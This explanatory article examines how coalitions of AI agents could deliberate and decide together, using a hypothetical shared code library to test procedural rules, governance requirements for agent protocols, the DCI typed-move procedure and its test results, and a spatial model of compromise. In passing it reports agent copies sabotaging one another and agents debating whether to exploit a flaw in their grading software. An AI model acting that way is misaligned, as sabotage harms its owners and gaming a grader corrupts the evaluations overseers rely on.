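# Protocols for deliberation between coalitions of AI agents

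## What deliberation between groups of AI agents is

Deliberation between groups of AI agents is a process in which agents that disagree exchange reasons before making a joint decision. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages with little supervision. Its owner is the person or organisation it acts for. Many agents can work in one shared system, such as a single body of program code, and they will not always agree on what to do. An agent's outlook is the goals, priorities and beliefs it uses to judge proposals. The term describes which proposals an agent supports and what reasons it gives, and implies nothing about inner experience. A coalition is a sub-group of agents that supports the same proposal or shares an outlook, however it formed.

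The practical questions are what rules coalitions of AI agents would need to reason together and reach a decision, and whether anyone can write those rules precisely and enforce them.

### A library with 100 maintainers

Suppose 100 AI agents maintain a shared library of code that many other programs rely on. One agent proposes replacing the routine that reads incoming files with a faster one. The new routine skips a safety check on each line and breaks programs written for the old one. A coalition of 55 agents puts speed first and supports the change. Another 30 put security first and want the check back. The remaining 15 put compatibility with old software first and would rather keep the old routine.

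The case is imaginary but plausible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a prototype in which Claude agents worked on one code repository with no agent in charge. Each agent chose its next problem and locked the task. Locks can keep two agents from doing the same job, but they help little when two agents have conflicting plans for the library.

The closing rule, which ends a deliberation and fixes its result, determines how much support the 55 need from other agents. Under a simple majority, they can carry the change without listening to anyone else. Under a two-thirds rule, they need 67 votes, and either of the smaller coalitions can supply the missing 12. Under a three-quarters rule, only the security coalition is large enough to help, and unanimity gives every agent a veto. Reasons can matter even under a simple majority, because if five of the 55 change their minds,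 the proposal has 50 votes and no majority.

### Negotiation, voting and orchestration

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) gives three conditions for calling deliberation among people collective: more than one person takes part, they make a joint decision, and their views can evolve through the discussion. The last condition matters most. An exchange in which no participant could change its view is not collective deliberation, even if it contains many arguments.

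*A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) defines deliberation between software agents more precisely. It builds on Walton and Krabbe's typology, which separates deliberation from persuasion, negotiation, inquiry, information-seeking and quarrelling. In this account, a deliberation is about what to do, begins with no participant committed to an answer, and is not a contest of personal interests. Participants may judge by different standards, but they share what they know. Hitchcock and colleagues classify a discussion as a negotiation if agents are unwilling to share information or preferences.

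Negotiation means trading concessions. The speed coalition might offer to back the security coalition's next proposal in return for its votes on this one. Both sides could gain from the deal without anyone changing their opinion of the new routine. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) distinguishes negotiation from deliberation partly by the number of parties. It describes negotiation as bilateral, between opposing interests, and deliberation as a whole community's reasoning toward a shared understanding. The number of parties seems a poor test, since three coalitions can trade concessions as readily as two. A better test is whether the parties are willing to share information and to revise their positions because of it.

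The strict definition is a problem for coalitions because agents that already back a proposal begin with a commitment. On a literal reading, the library case could never be a deliberation. It better fits a looser definition of deliberation as an exchange of reasons in which participants may start with a position but can change their views before a decision. Real exchanges will mix the types, as Hitchcock and colleagues accept, and some theorists make bargaining part of deliberation itself. In the model of *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026), participants bargain in successive rounds. Each round starts from the previous outcome, which pulls the positions they express towards it, and the bargain they reach becomes the next outcome.

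Voting adds up existing views without changing them. The same paper points out that in many public decisions the vote is only the last step and should not replace the discussion. Hitchcock and colleagues explain why discussion matters. The best option for the group may look second-rate to every member, because no member has all the relevant information. Suppose one speed agent has measured that the safety check adds almost no running time if it runs once per file instead of once per line, and a security agent knows that one check per file is enough to stop the known attacks. Neither has the full argument for a routine that is both fast and safe. If the agents vote immediately, the original proposal passes by 55 to 45 and nobody suggests the better version.

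Orchestration means assigning tasks to agents. In *E³-Orch* (2026), one component, the orchestrator, splits a request into subtasks, gives each to an agent, combines the results and decides whether to run another round. *InconLens* (2026) calls such centralised systems one of the most widely used designs. The worker agents don't need to reach a shared view, because the orchestrator makes the decisions.

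A related division of labour can go a very long way. Anthropic had a team of agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from a shared plan of smaller theorems, and they finished in a little under two weeks. But a proof checker can settle whether each piece is correct. No checker can settle whether speed matters more than compatibility, and that is where deliberation comes in. (Some authors use "orchestration" more widely. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) applies it to any structure that organises how agents interact, including structures without a centre. In that sense a deliberation would be one more kind of orchestration.)

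### What a protocol contains

A protocol is a precise statement of who may send which message when, and what each message changes. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), which tests language models in formal arguments, uses much the same idea: the protocol determines which moves are legal, how they alter the state of the dialogue and when the dialogue ends. Hitchcock and colleagues sort the rules into five kinds, which are easier to grasp with the library in view:

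- Commencement rules define when a dialogue starts, for instance whenever an agent files a change that would break existing programs.
- Locution rules list the permitted messages, such as asserting a claim, questioning it, contesting it or justifying it.
- Combination rules tie messages to their context. An agent that has asserted "the new routine is safe" may not later assert the opposite without first withdrawing the earlier claim.
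- Commitment rules define what an agent takes on by sending a message. An assertion typically goes into a public record of the claims that the agent supports, and the agent can retract it only under set conditions.
- Termination rules define when the dialogue ends and may also define its result, so the closing rule belongs here.

A protocol in this sense is run by software as well as written into each agent's instructions, because an agent can ignore a request to let everyone speak. The software can keep the vote closed until all three coalitions have had a turn. It can check the form and timing of a message, but it is much harder to establish whether the 55 agents gave the security coalition's argument any weight.

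### How coalitions arise

The most obvious source of conflicting objectives is different owners. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines an individualised objective as one that an agent can pursue even when it conflicts with other agents' objectives or with the purpose of the system. An agent working for a bank and an agent working for a games studio could both maintain the library and have quite different objectives for it. Copies of the same model can also have conflicting objectives. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same piece of server software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs and began sabotaging each other, though in some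 runs they worked out that their instructions conflicted and arranged a truce.

Agents that run on the same model can also form a coalition. Developers train their models differently, and training can instil a lasting outlook. In *Digital Pantheon* (2026), researchers deliberately trained agents to hold the commitments of particular political parties, gave them access to the party manifestos and had them negotiate a coalition agreement. The agents stayed partisan through long negotiations, though such stability may also make an agent hard to persuade. The experiment does not establish that ordinary commercial models differ in a comparable way. Copies of a single model can be very similar. When Anthropic started 30 of them together on a game-building project, 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

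Assigned roles are a weaker source. An operator may tell some agents to plan, others to write code and others to review it, and reviewers told to look for security holes will tend to side with each other. Lee and colleagues argue that such roles are not individualised objectives, because every agent still serves the same collective task. The operator could also dissolve the coalition by editing a few lines of instructions. Roles may not change much anyway. In the game-building project, Anthropic compared a plain prompt with one that prescribed types of team and one that put a "CEO" agent in charge, and found only small differences. But the games were bad in all three versions, so this is weak evidence about how roles affect a decision.

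Finally, agents can come to disagree while they work. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a run in which 100 DeepMind agents split over whether to exploit a flaw in their grading software.

The origin of a coalition affects what deliberation can achieve. If the 30 security agents object because they have read a report of an attack that the others have not seen, sharing the report may be enough. If they object because their owner has forbidden them to accept any weaker check, no argument from the other agents will remove that restriction. The agents must then settle the disagreement through a concession, a vote, or escalation (passing the decision to a human authority under stated conditions).

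In this literature, "coalition" can also mean a working team whose members need not agree on any proposal. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models agents that choose which team to join based on its members' abilities in areas such as mathematics and logic, and tests the model in 2,400 episodes. The paper says that analysis of how groups of language-model agents form was "conspicuously absent" from earlier work, which suggests the subject is young.

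### The model of human assemblies

People have long made decisions in divided groups. Edmund Burke called the British Parliament a "deliberative assembly" in 1774, and the phrase became the usual term for a body that meets to discuss and decide what to do together. Manuals of parliamentary procedure explain how such a body works, and the best known in the United States is *Robert's Rules of Order*.

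The rules first define who may take part and vote, and how many members must be present for a decision to count. In the library, a membership rule would settle whether an agent started that morning has a say. The assembly then takes one main question at a time, so nobody can bundle the new routine with popular bug fixes. Members have a right to speak in debate, so the 15 compatibility agents can make their case before the 55 outvote them. The majority decides, but those who lose the vote remain members and keep basic rights that the majority cannot take away. Overriding some of these rights requires a larger majority, such as two-thirds.

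It is uncertain how much of this carries over to agents. One vote per member is a sensible rule when members are hard to duplicate, but Anthropic notes that agents can be copied at will. Lee and colleagues warn that a turn-taking rule that works well in a small group may fail in a large one if agents learn to get in first by flooding the channel. Kang and Diponegoro took much of their list of requirements from *Robert's Rules* and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and they concede that non-Western traditions might have led them to a different list.

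### Where the evidence comes from

No accepted protocol exists for a case like the library. There is plenty of standards work on AI, but *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes efforts on models, content, identity, authorisation and discovery (how agents find one another and the services they need). Kang and Diponegoro examined five protocols that connect agents and found that none provides for voting or preserving dissent. Two drafts for the Ethereum blockchain come closer. *ERC-8033* (Parikh and Ross, 2025) proposes councils of agents that answer requests for information, a much narrower job than choosing between rival priorities. A newer draft, ERC-8436, covers group decisions by agents, people or programs and includes voting procedures and appeals. It entered Ethereum's repository in October 2026, but EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft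 Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) stresses that it is not an adopted standard.

So the evidence has to come from similar cases, none of which matches fully. Researchers have run small councils of agents under controlled conditions. Anthropic, for example, had groups of four discuss a choice between two options and then vote, but a group of four leaves little room for coalitions. Simulated societies can be far larger. Lee and colleagues cite one with 10,000 agents, but those agents had cooperative goals. Lee and colleagues also find that studies with competing goals often involve only two agents. Formal models give exact results, but the results depend on the models' assumptions. Hitchcock and colleagues, for simplicity, assumed that every participant must accept the decision. Human groups have the longest record of deliberation, but humans are very different from AI agents.

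### Five positions

There are three main views on what form the exchange should take. Some people want written rules for proposing, challenging, voting and recording dissent, like those of a parliament. Others would rely on a mediator, a non-voting participant that looks for texts several coalitions might accept. Sceptics of discussion think agents influence one another too easily for it to be safe, so they want each agent to judge separately and then vote.

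The other two positions concern who makes the rules, and either can be combined with any of those forms. The first is that the agents should make the rules, because they are closest to the work and can adapt the rules as it changes. The second is that the owners should set the rules from outside, because the owners bear the consequences and a dominant coalition could otherwise write rules in its own favour.

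## The case for a written procedure

The best argument for written rules is that software can enforce them when agents label their messages. In the library, a security agent can already tell the other 99 agents that dropping the safety check is dangerous. But if the warning is ordinary text, the software that carries it handles it like any other message, and cannot delay the vote until someone answers or make sure the warning appears in the record. The software can do both if the agent labels the warning as an objection to a particular proposal and the rules require these steps for objections.

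Kang and Diponegoro argue that the protocols that connect agents today can carry a vote or a challenge in a message, but define no way to interpret it, check it or enforce its consequences. Any operator who wants a group decision has to write those rules privately. That may be tolerable when one company runs all the agents. But if a bank and a games studio both have agents maintaining the library, and each has its own definition of a quorum, the two sets of agents may not agree on whether a vote took place.

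A written procedure also fixes the rules before anyone knows who will benefit from them. Once the 55 speed agents have counted their supporters, they have a reason to prefer decisions by simple majority. The 15 compatibility agents will be outvoted most of the time, so they have the most to gain from a guaranteed turn to speak and a lasting record of their reasons.

### Six requirements

Kang and Diponegoro list six things that a protocol must define before a community of agents can govern itself. Besides parliamentary procedure and Habermas, they draw on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, and on regulations such as the EU's AI Act. The regulations mainly supplied the last two of the six.

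- Membership covers admitting, inviting and removing participants and giving them roles. In the paper's sample messages, a moderator admits a security reviewer to a single decision in the role of sceptic.
- Deliberation means a structured exchange of arguments with turns, challenges and responses. A challenge names the claim it attacks and can demand evidence.
- Voting needs a quorum, rounds and a way of combining preferences into a result. The sample vote is a number on a continuous scale, −0.6 for fairly firm opposition, and it stays sealed until everyone has voted.
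- Preservation of dissent keeps minority positions in the decision record, with the dissenting agent's reasons.
- Human escalation needs a stated trigger. The sample rule sends a decision to a vice-president of engineering if the agents' mean confidence falls below 0.6.
- Audit requires a log that reveals tampering and lets an outsider reconstruct the decision step by step. Each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain.

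Kang and Diponegoro's claim that these six are sufficient for governance, as well as necessary, is doubtful because none of them covers who chooses the question. In the library, the question could determine the answer. The 55 speed agents win a simple-majority vote on "new routine, yes or no", but they might not win one on how often the safety check should run. The paper also treats deliberation and voting as the way to enforce norms, which leaves open what to do about an agent that ignores the result.

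### How today's protocols score

The paper rates the specifications of five protocols on each requirement, giving 2 points for full support, 1 for partial support and 0 for none, for a maximum total of 12. It counts only what a specification itself defines, not what developers could build on top of it.

| Protocol | Main job | What earned points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to tools and data | Audit (partial): sessions and structured replies from tools | 1 |
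| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Lets agents find one another and hand over tasks | Membership (partial): public "agent cards" listing abilities | 1 |
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | Structures messages between agents | Membership (partial): roles within a conversation. Deliberation (partial): propose, accept, reject and counter | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Routes messages across a network | Nothing | 0 |
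| ERC-8004 | Records agents' identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership (partial): a register of agents. Audit (partial): the blockchain's permanent history | 2 |

The total is 6 points out of a possible 60, and some of those points are generous. An A2A card shows that an agent exists but not which groups it belongs to.

A few of the zeros are open to argument too. MCP's elicitation feature lets a tool ask the user for input, for instance to confirm that it should delete three files. Kang and Diponegoro give it no credit for escalation because it sets no conditions under which a group's decision must go to a human. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) comes close to voting. Its validators check other agents' work, and a validator can be a committee in which a set number of members must agree, but the committee's procedure is left to whoever builds it.

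Kang works for DoiT International, a cloud-computing company that could profit from demand for governance software. The specifications are public, though, so anyone can check the scores.

The scores date from June 2026, and MCP has changed a good deal since. Its current version went live on 28 July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). It has no sessions, so each request stands alone and any copy of a server can handle it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP's single point rested partly on sessions and would now be harder to justify. The new version does standardise the labels developers use to follow a request from one system to the next. These labels help engineers find out what happened, but they don't reveal tampering.

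More importantly for deliberation, an MCP server may now contact a client only while handling a request from that client. A server running a debate would therefore have to wait for each compatibility agent to ask whether its turn had come, rather than calling on it to speak.

ACP arguably should not have had its own row, because it had merged into A2A in August 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). A2A has been fairly stable. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* still listed 1.0.0 as the supported version in November 2026, and the foundation's August announcement describes A2A in terms of discovery, delegation and the exchange of work. Developers have also built on ERC-8004. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines security checks for agents registered under ERC-8004, but these checks do not affect how the agents make decisions together.

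### An extension or a new layer

Kang and Diponegoro separate gaps that an extension could fill from gaps that need a new layer. An extension adds optional messages or rules to an existing protocol. The A2A documentation allows extensions to add new task states, so a developer could create ones such as "open for objections" and "voting". Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension by Twilio, a communications company, that publishes agents' response delay. But Kang and Diponegoro found no proposal for a governance extension. The people who run A2A do use governance rules among themselves. An extension can become official only if half of the steering committee's voting members are present and a majority of them approve.

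MCP's design is an obstacle because a client sends requests and a server responds, whereas every agent in a debate has to do both. A group also needs a lasting record of its members, open objections and the number of votes received. MCP leaves this to the application, although an application can issue an identifier for each debate and have agents include it in every request. MCP has had a formal process for extensions since July, which helps a little. ERC-8004 could in principle gain a register of deliberations, but writing every message to a blockchain would be too slow and expensive for a live discussion.

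Kang and Diponegoro conclude that governance is a missing layer above the existing protocols. A separate layer is attractive because the same rules would work whichever protocol carried the messages. The argument that a new layer is strictly necessary is weaker, since they accept that all six requirements could in theory become A2A extensions. They expected the gap to narrow within 6 to 12 months, mostly through such extensions. The visible progress so far has instead come from the Ethereum draft ERC-8436 and an internet draft on deliberation records.

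### A discussion made of typed moves

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) goes beyond a list of requirements and describes a procedure that agents could follow, called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI). It has four participants: the Framer works out what the problem is, the Explorer looks for new options, the Challenger looks for weaknesses, and the Integrator combines the results. Prakash calls them delegates, but they do not represent any group. Each role is a set of instructions that makes some kinds of contribution more likely without ruling out others, so a Challenger may still make a proposal.

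A session has five phases. During arrival, the participants agree on the question and its limits. Each then writes a first thought before reading anyone else's, so that whoever speaks first cannot set the direction. In mutual engagement, they respond to one another. In collective shaping, they sort the discussion into common ground, open disagreements and two to four candidate options. Closure produces the decision.

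Participants contribute through 14 types of move, which Prakash sorts into six families:

| Family | Moves | Likely failure without them |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | FRAME, CLARIFY, REFRAME | The group solves the wrong problem |
| Generative | PROPOSE, EXTEND, SPAWN | The first suggestion wins by default |
| Critical | ASK, CHALLENGE | Nobody tests the proposals |
| Integrative | BRIDGE, SYNTHESIZE, RECALL | Views pile up without a joint judgement |
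| Epistemic | GROUND, UPDATE | Claims lack evidence and nobody revises a view |
| Decisional | RECOMMEND | The discussion never ends |

SPAWN opens a smaller session on part of the problem, and RECALL retrieves its result. GROUND links a point to evidence, and UPDATE changes the sender's position.

Every move has a stance (such as critical or exploratory), an intention (such as testing an assumption), a target and a confidence level. The software rejects a badly formed move and prompts the agent to try again. Moves change a shared workspace, which has a separate section for disagreements so they don't get lost in a long transcript.

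In the library, the Explorer might be a speed agent, the Challenger a security agent, the Framer a compatibility agent and the Integrator a second speed agent. In move 1, the Explorer could send PROPOSE to adopt the fast routine without the safety check. In move 2, the Challenger sends CHALLENGE against move 1 because a malicious file could now get through. In move 3, the Framer sends REFRAME to change the question from whether the check should exist to how often it should run. In move 4, the Explorer sends GROUND with measurements showing that one check per file takes almost no time. The Challenger knows that one check per file stops the known attacks, so in move 5 it sends UPDATE and drops its objection on that condition. In move 6, the Integrator sends BRIDGE to create a new option, the fast routine with one check per file. In move 7, the Framer sends CHALLENGE against move 6 because programs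 written for the old routine would still break. In move 8, the Integrator sends RECOMMEND in favour of the option in move 6, which ends the exchange.

Because every challenge has a target, software can search the record for challenges that nobody answered. With free text, another language model would have to read the transcript and judge which objections were still open.

### How the discussion closes

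A separate algorithm takes the session from first proposals to a decision. Its stages run from 0 to 8:

- Stage 0 sets the question, the criteria and the limits. Prakash's experiments allowed two rounds, five options and three finalists.
- Stage 1 collects private proposals from each participant.
- Stage 2 merges duplicates and groups similar ideas into a short list of options.
- Stage 3 gathers support, challenges and evidence for each option. A new option can enter only if it is materially different, plausibly better, backed by evidence and early enough.
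- Stage 4 revises and merges options and drops any that another option beats on every count.
- Stage 5 scores the finalists.
- Stage 6 tests for convergence. The discussion can stop if one option leads by a set margin, if a large enough majority backs it, or if no fatal objection remains. Otherwise it returns to stage 3 while rounds remain.
- Stage 7 forces a decision if the rounds have run out.
- Stage 8 writes the decision record.

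The scoring rule in stage 5 deserves a closer look. For an option o, the total is

Total(o) = Σ_c w_c · Σ_d (s_doc · conf_d · ev_d · fit_d)

Here w_c is the weight of criterion c, and s_doc is the score that participant d gives the option on that criterion. The other three factors are the participant's confidence, the strength of its evidence and the evidence's relevance to the criterion. Suppose there is one criterion and two participants. One gives option A 8 points and option B 2, and the other gives the reverse. If the supporter of A reports a confidence of 0.9, the supporter of B reports 0.5, and all the other factors are 1, then A wins by 8.2 to 5.8. Because participants report their own confidence, an agent can gain influence by reporting higher confidence.

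Stage 7 applies three tie-breakers in order: the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons, the option with the smallest worst-case regret, and an option that is good enough under many assumptions. If all three fail, the Integrator chooses between the top two options. In the library example, the Integrator belongs to the speed coalition, so a speed agent would make the final choice.

Prakash proves that every session ends, because the number of rounds is capped, no options can be added after a cut-off, and the last tie-breaker always produces one winner. Any procedure with a time limit and a final tie-breaker will also end, and Prakash stresses that this does not show whether the decision is right.

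The decision record contains the chosen option and its rationale, the unresolved objections, a minority report, the next actions and the conditions for reopening the question. In the library example, the objections would include the unanswered move 7, and the minority report would preserve the case for keeping the old routine. A condition for reopening might be a new attack that gets past a single check, or more than 20 broken programs. Such conditions could help the 15 compatibility agents more than the minority report, because they allow the question to be reopened without first persuading the majority.

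The minority report is a weak point of this design because the algorithm assembles it from the session's records. In Prakash's sample session, four participants choose a design for a data system, and the minority report describes the losing design as "conceptually superior for auditability but impractical within constraints". That sounds more like the majority's judgment of the design than an argument for it. A procedure for coalitions should let the losing side write its own report, as Kang and Diponegoro's sample message for dissent would.

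### What the tests found

Prakash tested DCI on 45 tasks: ten on software architecture, ten on policy, and five each on hidden profiles, late evidence, risk analysis, disagreement and routine decisions. In a hidden profile, the facts that point to the right answer are scattered among the members, while the facts they all share point to a wrong one. All participants ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, with its reasoning mode switched off. A newer model scored each result from 1 to 10 without being told which system had produced it.

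Prakash compared DCI with four alternatives: a single agent, four agents debating freely, four agents answering separately with a judge model picking the best answer (which Prakash calls voting), and one agent sampling several lines of reasoning (self-consistency). Usage is measured in tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes.

| System | All tasks | Hidden profile | Disagreement | Routine | Tokens per task |
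|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 8.24 | 9.56 | 8.15 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Single agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 8.87 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Voting | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.68 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| Self-consistency | 8.65 | 9.08 | 7.83 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| Free debate | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.24 | 8.58 | 9,458 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, DCI scored 0.95 points higher than free debate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 1.54. This is the main evidence that structure helps once several agents are talking. About three-fifths of the gain comes from the ten software architecture tasks, where free debate did very badly, scoring 5.78 against DCI's 8.13. On the other 30 tasks, the average advantage is about half a point. Over all 45 tasks, the advantage is 0.49, and its confidence interval includes zero.

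The single agent scored 0.60 points higher than DCI overall, and DCI used about 62 times as many tokens. On routine decisions, DCI did worse than every competitor because the participants invented disagreements about simple problems. DCI clearly beat the single agent only on hidden-profile tasks, by 0.31 points. The single agent received the full problem in those tasks and scored 9.25, so they probably tested the pooling of scattered facts less severely than their name suggests.

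The disagreement column is the most relevant to coalitions, because its tasks involved competing positions that reasonable experts might hold. DCI scored slightly below free debate on these tasks and well below the single agent. Five tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results do not support the idea that DCI works best when participants hold rival views.

Prakash also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Versions without the four roles, without typed moves or without the closing algorithm all scored at least as high as the full system, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The reduced versions ran on only 25 tasks, so the comparison is loose. About half of sessions reached the forced decision of stage 7. Prakash warns that Challengers may soften their objections over several rounds, and that a formal procedure can create unwarranted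 confidence in a wrong answer.

Prakash responds to concerns about DCI's use of resources by arguing that efficiency is the wrong test. Some decisions need a process that people can inspect afterwards, and for those the record may justify the resources used. DCI produced a complete decision record every time and a minority report in 98% of cases, while none of the competitors produced a minority report.

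The reply is only partly convincing. DCI writes a minority report because its last stage requires one, and Prakash does not describe asking the competitors for anything similar. A single agent instructed to record the best case against its answer might do the same with far fewer resources. The single agent that Prakash tested also listed more risks per task than DCI (10.5 against 4.3) and more objections (7.3 against 3.8), which weakens Prakash's recommendation of DCI for bringing risks to light.

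A better defence is that handing the decision to a single agent is often not an option. When the bank's agents and the games studio's agents disagree, they would first have to settle whose agent decides. Prakash's test did not cover that situation, since every participant worked for the same experimenter on the same task.

### A record that outsiders can check

If accountability is the main benefit, a protocol could standardise the record without regulating the discussion. *Auditable Public Artifacts for Model-Independent Deliberation* (Mashayekhi, 2026) takes this approach. It is an internet draft, a working paper in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. An independent researcher wrote it, and it expires on 13 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

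The draft defines seven types of public record: claim, evidence, objection, revision, decision, failure and termination. Agents can reason privately however they like, but an outsider must be able to audit the decision from the public records alone. Agents must label each piece of evidence as an observation backed by a trace, material from an outside source, a model's own analysis or a hypothesis. For example, a speed agent that only estimated the delay caused by the safety check could not present its figure as a measurement.

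No record may change after publication. The software puts each one into a fixed format and computes a 64-character fingerprint from it, which becomes the record's identifier. If someone altered a single word of the compatibility agents' objection after the vote, its fingerprint would no longer match its identifier. A correction has to be a new record that points to the old one.

If an agent marks an objection as blocking, the final decision must show how the group dealt with it, and a majority vote cannot replace that answer. This is weaker than a veto, because the group can answer an objection by publicly rejecting it. The draft does not specify who may judge whether an answer is good enough. It also allows a discussion to end in deadlock, whereas DCI would force a choice. In the library, deadlock would leave the old routine in place and give the 15 compatibility agents what they wanted.

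An auditor who starts from a decision and follows the links could miss an objection. The decision points to the claim it adopts, but records point only to earlier records, so the claim cannot point to an objection filed later. The auditor would find that objection only if the decision also pointed to it. Mashayekhi names omitted objections as a threat. One remedy would be to make auditors start from every recent record as well as from the decision.

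The draft does not specify how messages travel, who may take part, how many rounds there are or how much each vote counts. It has no digital signatures, so a fingerprint proves that a text is unchanged but not who wrote it. The evidence is limited to one twelve-round exchange between different AI systems, a stress test that stopped in the second round, and 15 technical test cases on a single implementation. Mashayekhi acknowledges that none of this establishes accuracy, security or the ability to work at scale.

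Combining these designs would require reconciling even small details, such as how numbers are written. The draft bans decimal fractions, so Prakash's confidence levels and Kang and Diponegoro's sample vote of −0.6 would both need a new format.

### No message for a coalition

None of the three designs has a message by which a coalition can state, amend or withdraw a position. Kang and Diponegoro's sample messages admit individual agents, record their votes and preserve their dissent. In DCI, each move comes from one of the four participants, whose roles reflect styles of thinking rather than rival outlooks. Mashayekhi's records have no standard field for an author.

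The gap would soon cause trouble in the library. In move 5, one security agent accepted a single check per file, but UPDATE changes only the sender's position. The other 29 security agents may disagree or may not have seen the measurements. Under a two-thirds rule, the speed coalition might expect 85 votes for the compromise. If only 11 security agents support it, the proposal gets 66 votes and fails by one vote.

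Amending a position is just as awkward. The compatibility coalition might decide that it could accept the new routine if the old one stayed available for a year. Its 15 members would each have to send an update, probably in slightly different words, and the record would show 15 new opinions instead of one offer. If the security coalition has filed a blocking objection, the rules also need to specify whether one member can withdraw it for everyone.

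A2A and DCI each have a feature that comes close to supporting coalitions. One of A2A's example extensions introduces "squads" of agents and assigns them work according to their abilities, but a squad is only a working team. In DCI, a coalition could use SPAWN to hold its own session and RECALL to bring back the result, but the result would arrive as one participant's contribution, with no indication of how many members supported it.

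The problem becomes more pressing as the number of agents grows. Prakash tested councils of four and left open how larger ones would behave. If token use rises in proportion to the number of participants, as Prakash's estimate assumes, a session with all 100 library agents would use about 6 million tokens. Three coalitions with one speaker each would use far fewer, but this would require a fair way to choose the speakers.

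A message stating a coalition's position would need at least the exact text, a list of the members who support it and the method they used to agree. An amendment would have to name the version it replaces and show fresh support. A withdrawal would have to free the members from any votes they had promised. Mashayekhi's fingerprints would let each supporter endorse one exact wording that nobody could change later, but the endorsements would need signatures, which the draft omits. The rules would also have to specify how many members must endorse a text before it counts as the coalition's own, and whether members who refuse can file a minority report.

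## The case for a mediator that searches for compromises

A written procedure can ensure that every coalition gets a turn and that its objections are recorded, but someone still has to come up with a proposal that rival coalitions would accept. In the library, an agent had to think of having one check per file. Without that idea, the original proposal would have won, with the objections to it on record. People who favour a mediator therefore consider the search for widely acceptable proposals the main task, and the rules for debate and voting secondary.

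Coalitions are poorly suited to searching for compromises themselves, because an agent that reveals which concessions it would accept weakens its bargaining position. Each coalition therefore has a reason to hide what the others most need to know. A mediator can ask each coalition privately which concessions it would accept. It can also write dozens of drafts, including ones that no coalition would want to be seen proposing, and discard those that attract little support, which a language model can do in seconds.

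### Proposals as points in a space

Elkind, Grossi and colleagues (2020), in *United for Change*, put the search into mathematical form. In their model, every possible proposal is a point in a space, and so is the status quo, which stays in force if no change wins. Each agent has an ideal point. It supports a proposal if the proposal lies closer to its ideal than the status quo does:

d(v, p) < d(v, r)

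Here v is the agent's ideal, p the proposal, r the status quo and d the distance between two points. Agents form coalitions around proposals, and each agent backs one proposal at a time. They want to end up on the winning side, so an agent may leave a proposal for a less appealing one with more supporters, as long as it still prefers the new one to the status quo. The deliberation succeeds if it ends with all the supporters of a most widely supported proposal in one coalition behind it.

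Suppose the library's options lie on a line. The old routine is at 0, the new routine without the safety check is at 10, and more cautious versions of the new routine lie in between. The ideal point is 10 for the 55 speed agents, 4 for the 30 security agents, and −2 for the 15 compatibility agents, who want to undo an earlier change that broke some old programs.

| Agents | Distance to status quo (0) | Distance to a proposal at 10 | Distance to a proposal at 7 |
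|---|---|---|---|
| 55 at 10 | 10 | 0 (support) | 3 (support) |
| 30 at 4 | 4 | 6 (oppose) | 3 (support) |
| 15 at −2 | 2 | 12 (oppose) | 9 (oppose) |
| Total support | | 55 | 85 |

Every proposal between 0 and 8 wins the same 85 supporters. No proposal on the line can win all 100 agents, because the compatibility agents only support proposals below 0.

The speed agents might reject a compromise at 7 if the closing rule is a simple majority, since they could get 10 anyway. This problem doesn't appear in the model because its agents want a large coalition and accept anything better than the status quo. In practice, a mediator probably needs a closing rule that the largest coalition cannot satisfy alone, such as a two-thirds majority.

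The 15 compatibility agents seem impossible to satisfy because the line represents only one issue. Suppose a second number measures how strongly a proposal promises continued support for old programs. The status quo is at (0, 0), the speed agents are at (10, 0), the security agents at (4, 0) and the compatibility agents at (−2, 6). A proposal at (3, 3) is closer to all three coalitions than the status quo is: 7.6 against 10 for speed, 3.2 against 4 for security and 5.8 against 6.3 for compatibility. It wins the support of all 100 agents, although the speed agents give up a lot. I think this is the best argument for a mediator, whose most useful contribution may be to find a second issue on which the losing side can gain.

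### Which moves reach the best-supported proposal

Elkind and colleagues study four ways for coalitions to change:

- In a single-agent move, one agent switches to a coalition at least as large as its own. On the library's line, this gets stuck at 55 supporters. The speed agents would accept the security coalition's proposal at 4 but won't join a smaller coalition, and the security agents won't accept 10.
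- In a follow move, a whole coalition joins another and adopts its proposal. The speed coalition could follow the security coalition to 4, which gives 85 supporters but asks the larger side to make the entire concession.
- In a merge, two coalitions unite behind a new proposal that every member of both supports, such as 7.
- In a compromise, the members of two coalitions who support a new proposal leave to form a coalition around it, and the rest stay behind. The new coalition must be larger than either of the old ones.

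The next table gives the cases in which each move guarantees success.

| Permitted move | Line | Plane or higher dimension | Tree | Three or more yes-or-no issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No | No | No | No |
| Follow | Yes | No | No | No |
| Merge | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compromise between two coalitions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

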